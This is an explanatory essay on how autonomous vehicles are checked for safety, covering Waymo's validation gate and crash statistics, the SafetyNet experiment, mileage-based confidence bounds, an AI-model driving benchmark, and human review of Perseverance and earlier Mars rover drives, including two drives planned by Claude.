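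Learned models also make mistakes. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of Waymo's onboard software, warns that even the best models hallucinate, and that competitors add risk by relying on a single "end-to-end" network to do everything from processing sensor data to driving. He has a commercial reason to say so, since Waymo has spent more than 15 years on a slower and more expensive approach.

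### What Waymo discloses about its gate

In Waymo's cars, a generative network proposes trajectories and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies them. To make this possible, the system also describes the scene in terms an ordinary program can inspect, such as objects, their attributes and the road layout. A network that turned camera images directly into steering commands would give a checker much less information.

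Waymo's post leaves out most of what an outside engineer would need to judge this gate. It doesn't give the rules or thresholds, how often the gate rejects a trajectory, or what the car does after a rejection. It's also unclear how separate the gate is from the planner, because the part of the network that generates the trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the gate depends on those signals and on the same list of objects, both the planner and the gate could miss a pedestrian who isn't on the list, just as ENav and ACE both miss a rock that isn't in the height map.

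The post covers testing before release in much more detail. Waymo adapts one large model into three: the Driver, a Simulator that generates traffic for it, and a Critic that searches driving logs for poor behaviour. When the Critic finds some, the system generates better alternatives as training data, and the Simulator and Critic test whether the retrained Driver has improved. Sharing a model makes this loop efficient, but the three could also share its weaknesses. If the model represents some rare event poorly, the Simulator may never generate it and the Critic may fail to detect it in the logs. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace fully autonomous driving on real roads.

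### A rule-based check behind a learned planner

The SafetyNet experiment shows more clearly how much a gate can contribute. Vitelli and colleagues, at Toyota's Woven Planet, trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. Their gate then applied three kinds of test to each trajectory:

- whether the car could follow it within set limits on acceleration, steering and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes);
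- whether it would run a red light or stop sign, ignore a right of way or leave the road surface;
- whether it would overlap with the predicted position of another road user, or leave too little distance or time.

If a trajectory failed, the software generated simple alternatives that kept a steady speed, followed the vehicle ahead or made an emergency stop. It discarded any that failed the same tests and carried out the remaining one closest to the original plan.

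The team compared the planner with and without the gate in simulations built from another 80 hours of recorded driving.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions (within 5 cm of anything) | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The gate cut collisions by 95%, from one every 11 miles to one every 217. The exact reduction is uncertain because 80 hours of city driving at 15 to 20 mph covers only 1,200 to 1,600 miles, which would mean about six collisions with the gate on. The car also fell behind the human driver 29.5% more often, which Vitelli and colleagues consider a necessary trade-off.

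More training data helped the planner much less. Doubling the data from 150 to 300 hours reduced its average position error four seconds ahead from 1.22 to 1.18 m, and collisions also fell slowly. With the gate on, collisions stayed close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Most of the safety in this system came from a small set of rules, which weakens the case for relying on the learned planner itself.

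The gate also had a weakness, because it didn't fully allow for other road users departing from their predicted movements. In one simulated failure, the car was already close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback manoeuvre couldn't leave a comfortable gap. The newer gate that Lin and colleagues built for a language model avoids this by accounting for all possible movements instead of only the most likely ones. But their comparison with an unchecked driver involved two different planners, so it isolates the gate's effect less clearly than SafetyNet does.

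Vitelli and colleagues also drove a real car for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with human safety drivers on board. The fallback manoeuvre was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. A test of this length can show that the system works in ordinary traffic but is far too short to establish a crash rate.

### How many miles are enough

If a car crashes at a constant average rate of λ per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a crash is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

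e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n.

Even if SafetyNet's 150 miles passed without a crash, they would rule out only rates above one crash every 50 miles. At a higher rate, the car would probably have crashed by then. This estimate uses the statistical rule of three, which divides the number of crash-free miles by three.

The best-known use of this reasoning for cars is by Kalra and Paddock (2016) at RAND, a US research organisation. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, it would have to drive

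3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. Injuries are much more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so for them the same calculation gives only 3.9 million miles.

The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. After one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and after two to about 580 million. Even then, the test shows only that the car is at least as safe as the average human driver. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists three estimates of the mileage needed to prove an improvement. RAND's is 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, Volvo's is 5 billion for 50%, and Mobileye's is 30 billion for 99.9%. The paper criticises all three for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, a problem the rule of three avoids.

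Mobileye's figure of 30 billion miles comes from the RSS paper, where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use it to argue against relying on mileage at all. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours and assume that society will accept driverless cars only if they are a thousand times safer, which means one fatal accident per billion hours. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Driving that far without a fatal accident still wouldn't show with 95% confidence that a car met the target, because a car that narrowly missed it would have about a 37% chance of doing the same. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires 90 billion miles without a fatal accident.

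They also object that the count has to restart whenever anyone changes the planning software, because even one changed line might introduce a new failure. Simulation doesn't solve this, in their view, because a simulator that has been shown to predict the right crash rate for one version of the software can still be wrong about the next. The new version might, once in 100 million times, do something odd that confuses human drivers. The old version never did this, so nobody has tested whether the simulated drivers react to it as real ones would.

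The kind of driving also matters, because a developer could build up a good record on empty roads. Some companies also count disengagements, when a safety driver has to take over, because these happen more often than crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that near misses predict crashes well in the rare, difficult cases.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars have since covered enough distance to test some of these arguments. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. It compares its cars' crashes on surface streets with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

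| Most serious outcome counted | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation on those counts, so they account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human baseline.

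That baseline uses police crash reports and estimates of the distance driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For injuries, Waymo raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%.

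The comparison with human drivers also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crash per million miles because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so Waymo compares its fleet with the human rate for crashed vehicles. Using the human rate for crashes instead would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

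The human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, and many of the cars are old. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo over 25 million miles accounted for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo with people driving recent models. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. Nobody has a similar baseline for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's cars therefore have a safer record than the average driver around them, but the gap would probably be smaller for a careful driver.

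The latest peer-reviewed version of the comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is smaller, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found significantly fewer crashes than with human drivers at all three levels of severity. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87 to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. This is Waymo's own research and Waymo supplies the mileage, but the crash reports come from the US road-safety regulator's public data, so other researchers can count the crashes themselves.

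Waymo's smallest reduction was in crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Up to June 2026 there were 88 of these with injuries, against 169 expected with human drivers, a reduction of 48%. They made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but a sixth of those expected. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out, a crash type can become rarer and still make up a larger share of the total if its rate falls by less than the overall rate. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and the totals don't show how often its car was hit from behind. RSS's guarantee would cover only the cases in which the Waymo car hits the one in front.

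Waymo's record is strong enough to show that it has fewer crashes involving injuries or airbag deployments than human drivers, at least on the streets where it operates. The record also shows fewer serious-injury crashes overall, but there is too little data to show this for every city. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles with no serious-injury crash. By the rule of three, the true rate there could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22.

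Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence that a fleet was safer. In the meantime, Waymo's researchers have reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo Driver. The Waymo Driver avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the simulation represents the people involved.

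### When the software changes

Waymo has two answers to the objection about software changes. It combines the miles from all its releases because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. Safety researchers do the same when they assess automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. Waymo also says that each new release must meet its published approval criteria (Waymo, 2025) before it can drive, however good the record of earlier releases. It defends this approval process in a safety case, which Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a developer decides that its system is safe enough. The crash record is a later check on whether the process works.

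This reply is reasonable, and the record gives it some support. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that an earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. The reduction was still 82% after the mileage had grown 38-fold. But the reply makes the record less direct evidence about the car on the road today. The record gives reason to expect the next release to be safe if Waymo changes and tests it much as it did the earlier ones. That expectation would be weaker for a completely new kind of planner than for a small correction.

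The rule of three also indicates how quickly a bad release would show up on the road. To show that a release causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers, whose rate is 0.21 per million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so this could take weeks. Showing that the release is as good as Waymo's whole record of three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles would take another 271 million miles without one. Driving a large fleet can therefore reveal a disastrous change fairly soon but can't confirm that each release matches the fleet's average, and passengers and other road users bear the risk in the meantime.

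The demand for a thousandfold improvement raises a separate disagreement about what the public will accept. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) also considers the danger that a crash by an immature system could cause a public backlash large enough to stop the industry.

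### Drivers without a record

Waymo's results don't carry over to other driving systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They propose that independent testers assess systems this way before widespread deployment. The objection to simulators is weaker here, because a simulator doesn't have to be accurate to one event in a billion to reveal a system that crashes every few hundred miles.

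General-purpose AI models have even less of a driving record. In *DrivingBench* (2026), Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler had four of them drive a real Toyota Corolla round a 127 m course of cones in a car park. The models received camera images and chose the steering, speed and duration of each movement. The car kept moving while a model worked out its next command, and braked if the current command expired first. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation, so it could learn from its mistakes.

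| Model | Share of the course completed in each attempt | Median time from the previous action to a movement command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, 100% | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% | 5.4 s |

Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. They often diagnosed their errors correctly but didn't always act on the diagnosis. Grok planned to send each command before the previous one expired, but then sent all three commands of its next attempt too late. Delay made the errors worse. With Astra, the car typically moved about 4 m between taking a picture and accepting the command based on it. Fable's best attempt ended after it chose a gentle right turn 20 seconds after its last picture, when the car needed a much sharper turn.

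An earlier version of the test included a gate that rejected paths the car couldn't follow. In one trial run, the car moved 2.4 m while the model was planning, and the gate then refused a valid turn because the car was no longer near the start of the path. After every refusal, the model had to go through another slow round of planning, so Ramabadran and colleagues replaced most refusals with automatic limits on steering. Neither version checked for collisions. A person with a foot over the brake watched for them instead and ended all ten failed attempts.

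Astra took 4 minutes and 44 seconds to finish a course that a person could drive in well under a minute. Each model had only one trial, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat. Even if Astra finished all of its next ten independent runs, its true failure rate on this traffic-free course could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

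## The case for human review before execution

In the DrivingBench trials, a person with a foot over the brake ended every failed attempt. Commands take too long to reach Mars for anyone to intervene like this, so missions there have people review the plan before the rover drives, while there is still time to study the ground and change the route.

Human review can catch hazards that a height map doesn't show, because the map contains only the shape of the ground. Loose sand can be as flat as solid rock, and the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. AutoNav analyzes only the geometry of terrain (Rankin, Del Sesto et al., *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, 2023), so human planners have to mark everything else the rover should avoid, including possible sand traps, rocks that scientists want to keep intact, and sample tubes the rover has left on the ground. People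 check a path against the height map itself far more slowly than ACE does, and probably less accurately.

### A planning day

Rankin and colleagues describe a spring 2022 campaign in which Perseverance had to reach an ancient river delta as quickly as possible. The rover drove 5,063 m in 31 sols (Martian days), and AutoNav planned 94.8% of that distance.

Weeks earlier, the human planners had chosen to send the rover around Seitah, a region of rock outcrops and sand, instead of straight across it to the delta. This was their most important decision. The direct route was 2.4 km long and the detour was 4.8 km. The planners studied orbital maps in which each pixel covers 30 to 60 cm, and expected AutoNav to drive 200 to 250 m a day on the detour but less than 50 m on many days in Seitah. At 50 m a day, the direct route would have taken 48 days of driving, compared with 19 to 24 for the detour.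 The detour was also safer because it had fewer rocks and less sand. AutoNav could not have made this comparison because it assesses terrain only about 15 m ahead. The planners forecast 22 drives for the detour, and the rover needed 24.

A planning day normally starts with an analyst reviewing data from the rover's previous drive and giving a "Go" or "No-Go" for driving again. The analyst mainly checks whether a fault stopped the rover early, whether it is stable with all its wheels on the ground, and whether the latest pictures or the height map show a hazard near it. Wheel slip and AutoNav's detours have lower priority, and some of the data on them may arrive too late. The team also sees only some of the pictures from the drive, because the rover takes about one pair per metre and usually sends only every fifth pair to Earth.

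The planners then draw the next drive. They choose the exact path for up to the first 30 m, using a 3D model of the ground built from the rover's latest pictures. They can also use this model to simulate how the rover will interact with the terrain. Beyond that stretch, they set waypoints along the orbital route, about 120 m apart or less in this campaign, and AutoNav finds the path between them. They also draw keep-in and keep-out zones to limit where the rover can go.

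A program called MobSketch turns this drawing into commands, so the planners no longer have to write them by hand. Other programs estimate how long the drive will take and check that the commands are consistent. Timing matters because the rover can drive only when its motors are warm and the Sun is out of the cameras' view, and it generally has to stand still for radio contacts. These limits left at most four and a quarter hours for driving on any day of the campaign.

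After a final review, the team transmits the commands, the rover drives, and its new pictures start the next round. The team planned 27 drives during the campaign, and 24 took place. It withheld one after a simulation tool on Earth failed, probably because the long drive generated more simulated messages than the tool could store. The other two did not take place after a software bug reset the rover's computer mid-drive. That reset also led to the analysts' only No-Go.

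### When people overrule the onboard check

Human planners also take over when AutoNav is too cautious. When Perseverance landed, ENav rejected any ground steeper than 16°, a limit engineers had based on the test rover Scarecrow's worst performance in pure sand. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that in March 2024 the rover reached terrain too steep or rocky for these settings, and people had to guide it for two months. Guiding the rover this way is slow, because planners need a good view of the ground before they can choose an exact path across it. Up to December 2025, the rover's longest one-day drive in UNGUARDED mode was 93 m, compared with 403 m in AVOID_ALL.

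Verma and colleagues explain that NASA's figure of over 90% autonomous driving includes drives in which the rover mapped the terrain but followed the path humans had planned, regardless of what it found. These drives made up 15% of the distance driven up to September 2024. During them, only the human reviewers both assessed the terrain ahead and could reject the path.

Sometimes the planners switch off a protection because they understand why it is failing. Near the top of the crater rim, Perseverance crossed 75 m of ground so featureless that it could not track its position by comparing pictures, which stopped two drives. For the next drive, Maimone and colleagues report, the planners disabled the normal protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 m. They reasoned that the ground was firm and that the rover was designed to free itself even after its wheels had turned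 through 20 m without moving it forward. The measurements failed for the first 26 m and then recovered. A fixed rule could not have accounted for these facts, but the same freedom would let a mistaken planner remove a check that the rover needed.

Reviewers do make mistakes. The team expected the Summerland Trail, on the way up to the rim, to be an easy climb because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground the rovers had crossed before. The soil turned out to be so loose that many drives failed. Planners also expected AutoNav to have difficulty with a boulder field west of a site called Emerald Lake, but it got through fairly easily.

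It is hard to measure how often reviewers are wrong. ACE's decisions could be compared with an exact calculation on 80 simulated terrains, but a mission never drives the routes its reviewers reject, so it rarely finds out which of them were safe.

### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

Human drivers had planned rover routes on Mars for 28 years before JPL used an AI model to plan the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. JPL's engineers gave the model, Anthropic's Claude, data and experience from their years of driving the rover. Claude then used slope data and images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, to identify bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

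Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers originally developed for the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

The engineers ran the commands through the digital twin, and the rover's drivers reviewed the route. According to Anthropic, the route needed only minor changes. Anthropic gives one example, in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital pictures did. The drivers split the route more finely there than Claude had.

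Perseverance then drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second, with AutoNav still steering. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the possible paths the rover evaluated along the way, and JPL's map shows the planned and actual routes separately.

Some accounts of the drives leave out most of this supervision. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) describes the route as "planned and executed entirely" by a vision-language model. JPL says that the AI created the route without input from human route planners, using the same imagery and data as they do. Both statements fit poorly with Anthropic's account of the corridor, where drivers changed the route because they had images that the model lacked. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) more cautiously describes drives planned with the help of AI-generated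 waypoints.

A review is worthwhile when the reviewer has information that the planner lacked. In the corridor example, the drivers could find a weakness in Claude's route because they had ground pictures that Claude didn't. ACE has no such advantage over ENav, because both use the same height map. Giving Claude the ground pictures would probably improve its routes, but the drivers would then be less likely to catch what it missed.

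### What the 500,000 variables establish

JPL and Anthropic both say the simulation covered more than 500,000 variables, but they describe its purpose differently. JPL says engineers verified these telemetry variables to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

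Both descriptions could be partly right. Running commands on a simulated rover shows engineers whether the software accepts them, where the rover should end up and whether the drive fits in the available time. These checks are useful when a language model writes the commands, because it could write an invalid one or misplace a waypoint.

Hazards are harder to predict, because for most of a long drive the planners' terrain data comes from orbit. A rock 40 cm across would fill about one pixel of an orbital image, and the image doesn't measure how much grip the wheels will have on sand. The simulation could therefore reveal a steep slope or a large boulder on the route but would miss many of the smaller rocks that ACE looks for.

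The large number of variables is not evidence of safety either. Neither JPL nor Anthropic explains whether a "variable" is a separate quantity or a single reading of one. The second drive lasted two and a half hours, or 9,000 seconds, so a simulator that recorded 56 quantities once a second would produce about 500,000 readings. If each variable is a reading, a longer drive would increase the total without testing for any new kind of danger. Neither organization reports that the simulation found a problem, and the only change Anthropic describes came from people looking at pictures.

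Sources also disagree about what the digital twin is. JPL calls it a virtual replica, but ScienceAlert identifies it as the Vehicle System Test Bed, a physical engineering model of the rover in JPL's Mars Yard. A physical model can reveal problems with real wheels and motors, but it can't drive over the terrain of Jezero's rim. The test bed isn't always available, either. Engineers had removed some of its wheel motors for tests that requalified Perseverance for a longer life, which delayed testing of new driving software by months in 2025.

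### What two supervised drives can show

The drives show that a general-purpose AI model can plan a route that the rover's software accepts and that experienced drivers are willing to send after small changes. The task suits such a model better than DrivingBench did, because Perseverance did not move until the plan was ready.

Two drives are almost no evidence of how often a route from Claude would be dangerous. If 78% of its routes were bad, there would still be about a 5% chance of two good ones in a row (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). The drives also didn't test Claude's routes on their own, because the drivers had corrected them and AutoNav could steer round rocks. It's unclear whether the change at the corridor prevented an accident. During the 2022 campaign, AutoNav drove over small sand ripples with very little slip, so the original route might also have worked.

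JPL could collect much better evidence without sending anything to Mars. Claude could plan routes for earlier drives, and drivers could count the dangerous mistakes in its routes and the human ones without knowing which was which. The engineers would have to choose drives whose results Claude had not already seen, since they had given it data from years of driving.

NASA does not appear to have announced another AI-planned drive since these two, or published a technical paper on them. Maimone and colleagues cover the rover's driving up to 21 December 2025 in detail but don't discuss these two drives. In October 2026, Verma wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the team was still exploring using generative AI to plan routes.

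### Driving on before anyone has seen the last drive

People were already reviewing less of each drive before Claude planned one. The team works five days a week, so a plan sent on Friday usually covers three sols. The planners may have ground-level images for the start of the first drive, but on later sols the rover relies entirely on AutoNav to avoid hazards.

On weekdays, the planners sometimes have to start work before the rover's latest data arrives. Normally they would wait for the data before planning the next drive, which can limit the rover to driving every other day. In 2022 they developed a way to extend a drive without knowing where the rover was. The new plan repeats the earlier commands and adds waypoints at the end. The rover stores the number of its current leg in memory that survives a restart, so it can skip the legs it has finished. The plan has to work even if the rover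 never left its starting point or went far off the route to avoid an obstacle.

The rover drove a record 699.9 m on sols 407 to 409 of the mission. NASA calls this the "longest drive without human review", but people were still planning each day.

| Sol | Distance | What the planners knew about the previous drive |
|---|---|---|
| 407 | 209 m | normal planning, with the rover's position known |
| 408 | 274 m | nothing yet from sol 407 |
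| 409 | 217 m | results from sol 407, but not from sol 408 |

Each drive began without the usual assessment of the previous one. The planners had still reviewed the general route weeks earlier, marked zones to avoid and sent new waypoints each day. They relied on AutoNav to deal with rocks and on the rover's fault protection to stop it if something broke. There was some evidence that this protection worked. After the software reset earlier in the campaign, the rover did not attempt the drives planned for the next two days.

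### Finding its position without people

The planners could not keep extending drives like this indefinitely, because the rover's position error kept growing. The keep-out zones are fixed on an orbital map, so the larger the error, the further the rover has to stay from them. On sol 385, Perseverance had to pass between two craters whose rims the planners had marked as keep-out zones. It had driven about 470 m since the start of the plan, and its position uncertainty was now too large for it to find a path that was certain to avoid both zones, so it stopped after only 14 m that day. The planners had expected this and used new pictures to correct its position estimate, and it then drove through.

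If the uncertainty in the rover's position is u, the rover has to keep an extra distance u from the zones on both sides. A corridor between them must then be at least 2u wider than the rover itself needs. An uncertainty of 35 m adds 70 m to the width, while the 25 cm that the rover's own map matching achieves adds half a metre.

In onboard global localisation, the rover takes five pairs of pictures, converts them into a view from above and compares that view with a stored orbital map. The software runs on a commercial processor that the rover originally carried to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. This processor is more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main computers, but its memory has no protection against radiation. Maimone and colleagues found at least 46 bits that could change from 1 to 0 within seconds, so repeated calculations from the same pictures gave slightly different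 positions.

The engineers therefore blocked the parts of memory containing these bits. The rover also repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 cm. On 2 February 2026, the first attempt failed a memory check, but the next two gave identical results and the rover adopted the new position. Two weeks later, the first two attempts agreed.

This comparison protects well against random memory errors, but it would not detect an error in the orbital map or a false match that the software makes every time, because both runs use the same map and pictures. A wrong position would be more dangerous than an uncertain one, since the rover would shrink its margins around the keep-out zones when it should keep them wide. People still choose and upload the map in advance, so some of the human review now happens weeks before the drive. For the February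 tests, they sent the map in December.

People have also handed part of the rover's scheduling over to software. Until October 2023, they fixed the time of each activity in advance. Since then, software called On Board Planner has adjusted the schedule to the conditions on Mars and to how long activities really take (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026).

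Judging whether the ground is slippery has been harder to automate. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) uses data from about 500 sols of Perseverance's driving, including pictures and estimates of slip, to develop a system that judges how easily the rover can cross the ground ahead. The researchers tested it on a rover on Earth that matches Perseverance's weight and mobility. According to IFLScience, human planners still have to find the best and safest route.

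Fewer people are available to review Perseverance's routes. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 members left the team that operates the rover's robotic systems, which reduced its size by 53.2%, and the mission replaced only 40% of those losses. JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude would halve the time needed to plan a route. Drivers can still examine each route as carefully as before if the time saved comes from drawing waypoints, but if they also spend less time on the review, they may miss features such as a corridor between sand ripples.

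## Where the model and the world part

A formal proof about a vehicle shows that if certain assumptions hold, the vehicle will keep a stated property, such as never hitting the car in front. The guarantee has no exceptions within the model, but mathematics cannot show that a particular road or Martian slope fits the model. ACE, RSS and fail-safe trajectories all depend on the same six kinds of assumptions.

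| Assumption | For a rover | For a car |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors place everything correctly, within a stated error | The height map includes every rock | The object list includes every pedestrian |
| The vehicle moves as its equations describe | Turning the wheels moves the rover | The tyres grip when the car brakes |
| The numbers in the model are right | The tilt limit and the map margin are strict enough | The car in front brakes no harder than assumed |
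| Others behave as assumed | Nothing else moves | Drivers obey the traffic rules |
| The software carries out the model | The program computes the same ranges as the equations | The program computes the same distances as the formula |
| The property covers the harm that matters | Tilt and clearance are the only dangers | Not causing a collision is enough |

If one of a proof's assumptions fails, an accident may not follow, but the proof can no longer rule one out or help estimate the remaining danger. NASA's Mars vehicles are good test cases because their engineers have published what the checks covered and what went wrong. Most of these vehicles used ordinary safety checks rather than formally proved ones, but the checks relied on assumptions that a proof would also have needed.

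### Sand that looked like other sand

*Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) describes how Opportunity's drivers had to choose between speed and checking on the plain of Meridiani. In "blind" driving, the rover followed a fixed path at up to 124 m per hour and estimated its distance by counting wheel turns. Limits on tilt, suspension angles and motor current could stop it, but nothing measured its real progress. Visual odometry measured that progress by comparing pictures, but it reduced the top speed to 10 m per hour because the processor often needed two to three minutes for each pair of images. On firm, level ground the wheels slipped by less than 5%, so the drivers drove blind for as far as they could see, at first for over 100 m at a time. Meridiani had almost no rocks, and none of its many sand ripples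 had caused any trouble.

On 26 April 2005 Opportunity was nearly 40 m into a 90 m drive when its wheels began to slip on a ripple 2.5 m wide and a third of a metre high. According to JPL's *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights*, the wheels kept turning for long enough to have covered the remaining 50 m. The rover stopped only after it tried to turn at the end of the drive and sensed that it hadn't turned properly. By then its 25-cm-diameter wheels had dug in more than 10 cm. JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005) reports that freeing the rover took more than five weeks.

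The failed assumption was that turning the wheels moves the rover. AutoNav would probably not have avoided the ripple either, since Biesiadecki and colleagues say it was not a geometric hazard and the rover's software recognised hazards only by their shape. The driving record was no better a guide than the model. Opportunity had crossed a great many ripples safely, which was the main reason for driving blind over the next one.

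In *A Mars Rover's Great Escape*, the mission's principal investigator, Steve Squyres, said the team would stop making long blind drives for a while and turn many safety checks back on. The most important change was a regular slip check. According to SpaceRef, rover driver Scott Maxwell said Opportunity now stopped about every 5 m to measure its slip. If the wheels lost their grip, they could spin for the equivalent of about 5 m of driving before the rover detected the slip, instead of 50 m.

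In autumn 2005 the team planned a 45 m drive for Opportunity with a slip limit of 40%. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) reports that the rover measured 44.5% slip after the first 5 m of wheel travel and stopped. It had moved about 2.8 m. On its next drive it returned to solid rock.

A slip check can detect soft sand only after the wheels are in it, so it can't keep the rover out. The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* describes how Opportunity got stuck again in May 2006, with its rear wheels buried partway up their hubs. It stopped when it detected that it was making no progress, and Squyres judged the situation less serious than the one the year before. In April 2009 the rover drove 94 m before its slip exceeded the limit, and NASA reports that its left wheels were already partly embedded. It backed up only 28 cm the next day and 3.7 m the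 day after.

### Spirit at Troy

Spirit got permanently stuck in the spring of 2009 at a site that the team called Troy. According to JPL's *Spirit Close to "Troy," Sol 1871*, the rover's wheels broke through a darker top layer into lighter, soft soil. Troy appears in the middle distance of a panorama that Spirit took before it got there, and NASA describes the site in that image as "inconspicuous". Rayl (2010) adds that the rover was on the edge of a shallow, sand-filled crater and that its left wheels broke through without warning.

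This hazard depended on the strength of a crust and on what lay under it, so neither people nor software could have found the danger by measuring the shape of the surface more accurately. Spirit also no longer moved as designed, because one of its six wheels had stopped working in 2006.

The team tried to reproduce Spirit's situation on Earth. JPL's *Test Rover Sinks into Prepared Soil* (2009) shows engineers deliberately sinking a test rover in soft soil. They planned to put a rock underneath it next, to match Spirit's position more closely. In November 2009 a second wheel on Spirit failed, according to Physics Today's *Spirit lives on Mars*, and on 26 January 2010 NASA declared the rover a stationary research platform. The mission, originally planned for three months, had lasted more than six years (NASA's *Mission News*, 2010).

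An earlier drive shows that pictures can reveal little about grip. Spirit was climbing a 16° slope when it reached 100% slip, meaning its wheels turned without moving it forward. A few metres further on, the slope was 19° but the slip was only 20%. Biesiadecki and colleagues could find no visible difference between the two patches, so any rule based on slope and appearance would have wrongly treated the steeper patch as at least as dangerous.

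### How Perseverance measures slip

Visual odometry was too slow for Spirit and Opportunity to use all the time. Perseverance has the computing power to use it for over 99% of its driving, so it can measure slip almost continuously. *Learning to Drive on Mars* defines slip as

S = |p_wheel − p_visual| / d_wheel,

where p_wheel is the position that the rover would have reached if its wheels hadn't slipped, p_visual is the position measured from the pictures, and d_wheel is the distance that the wheels have turned through. If the wheels turn through 1 m and the rover moves 0.7 m forward, S is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if the rover moves the full metre forward but drifts 0.3 m sideways, which on a slope can be the more dangerous of the two. The paper gives slip as a number between 0 and 1, but a rover that slides backwards while trying to climb can exceed 1, and Spirit did.

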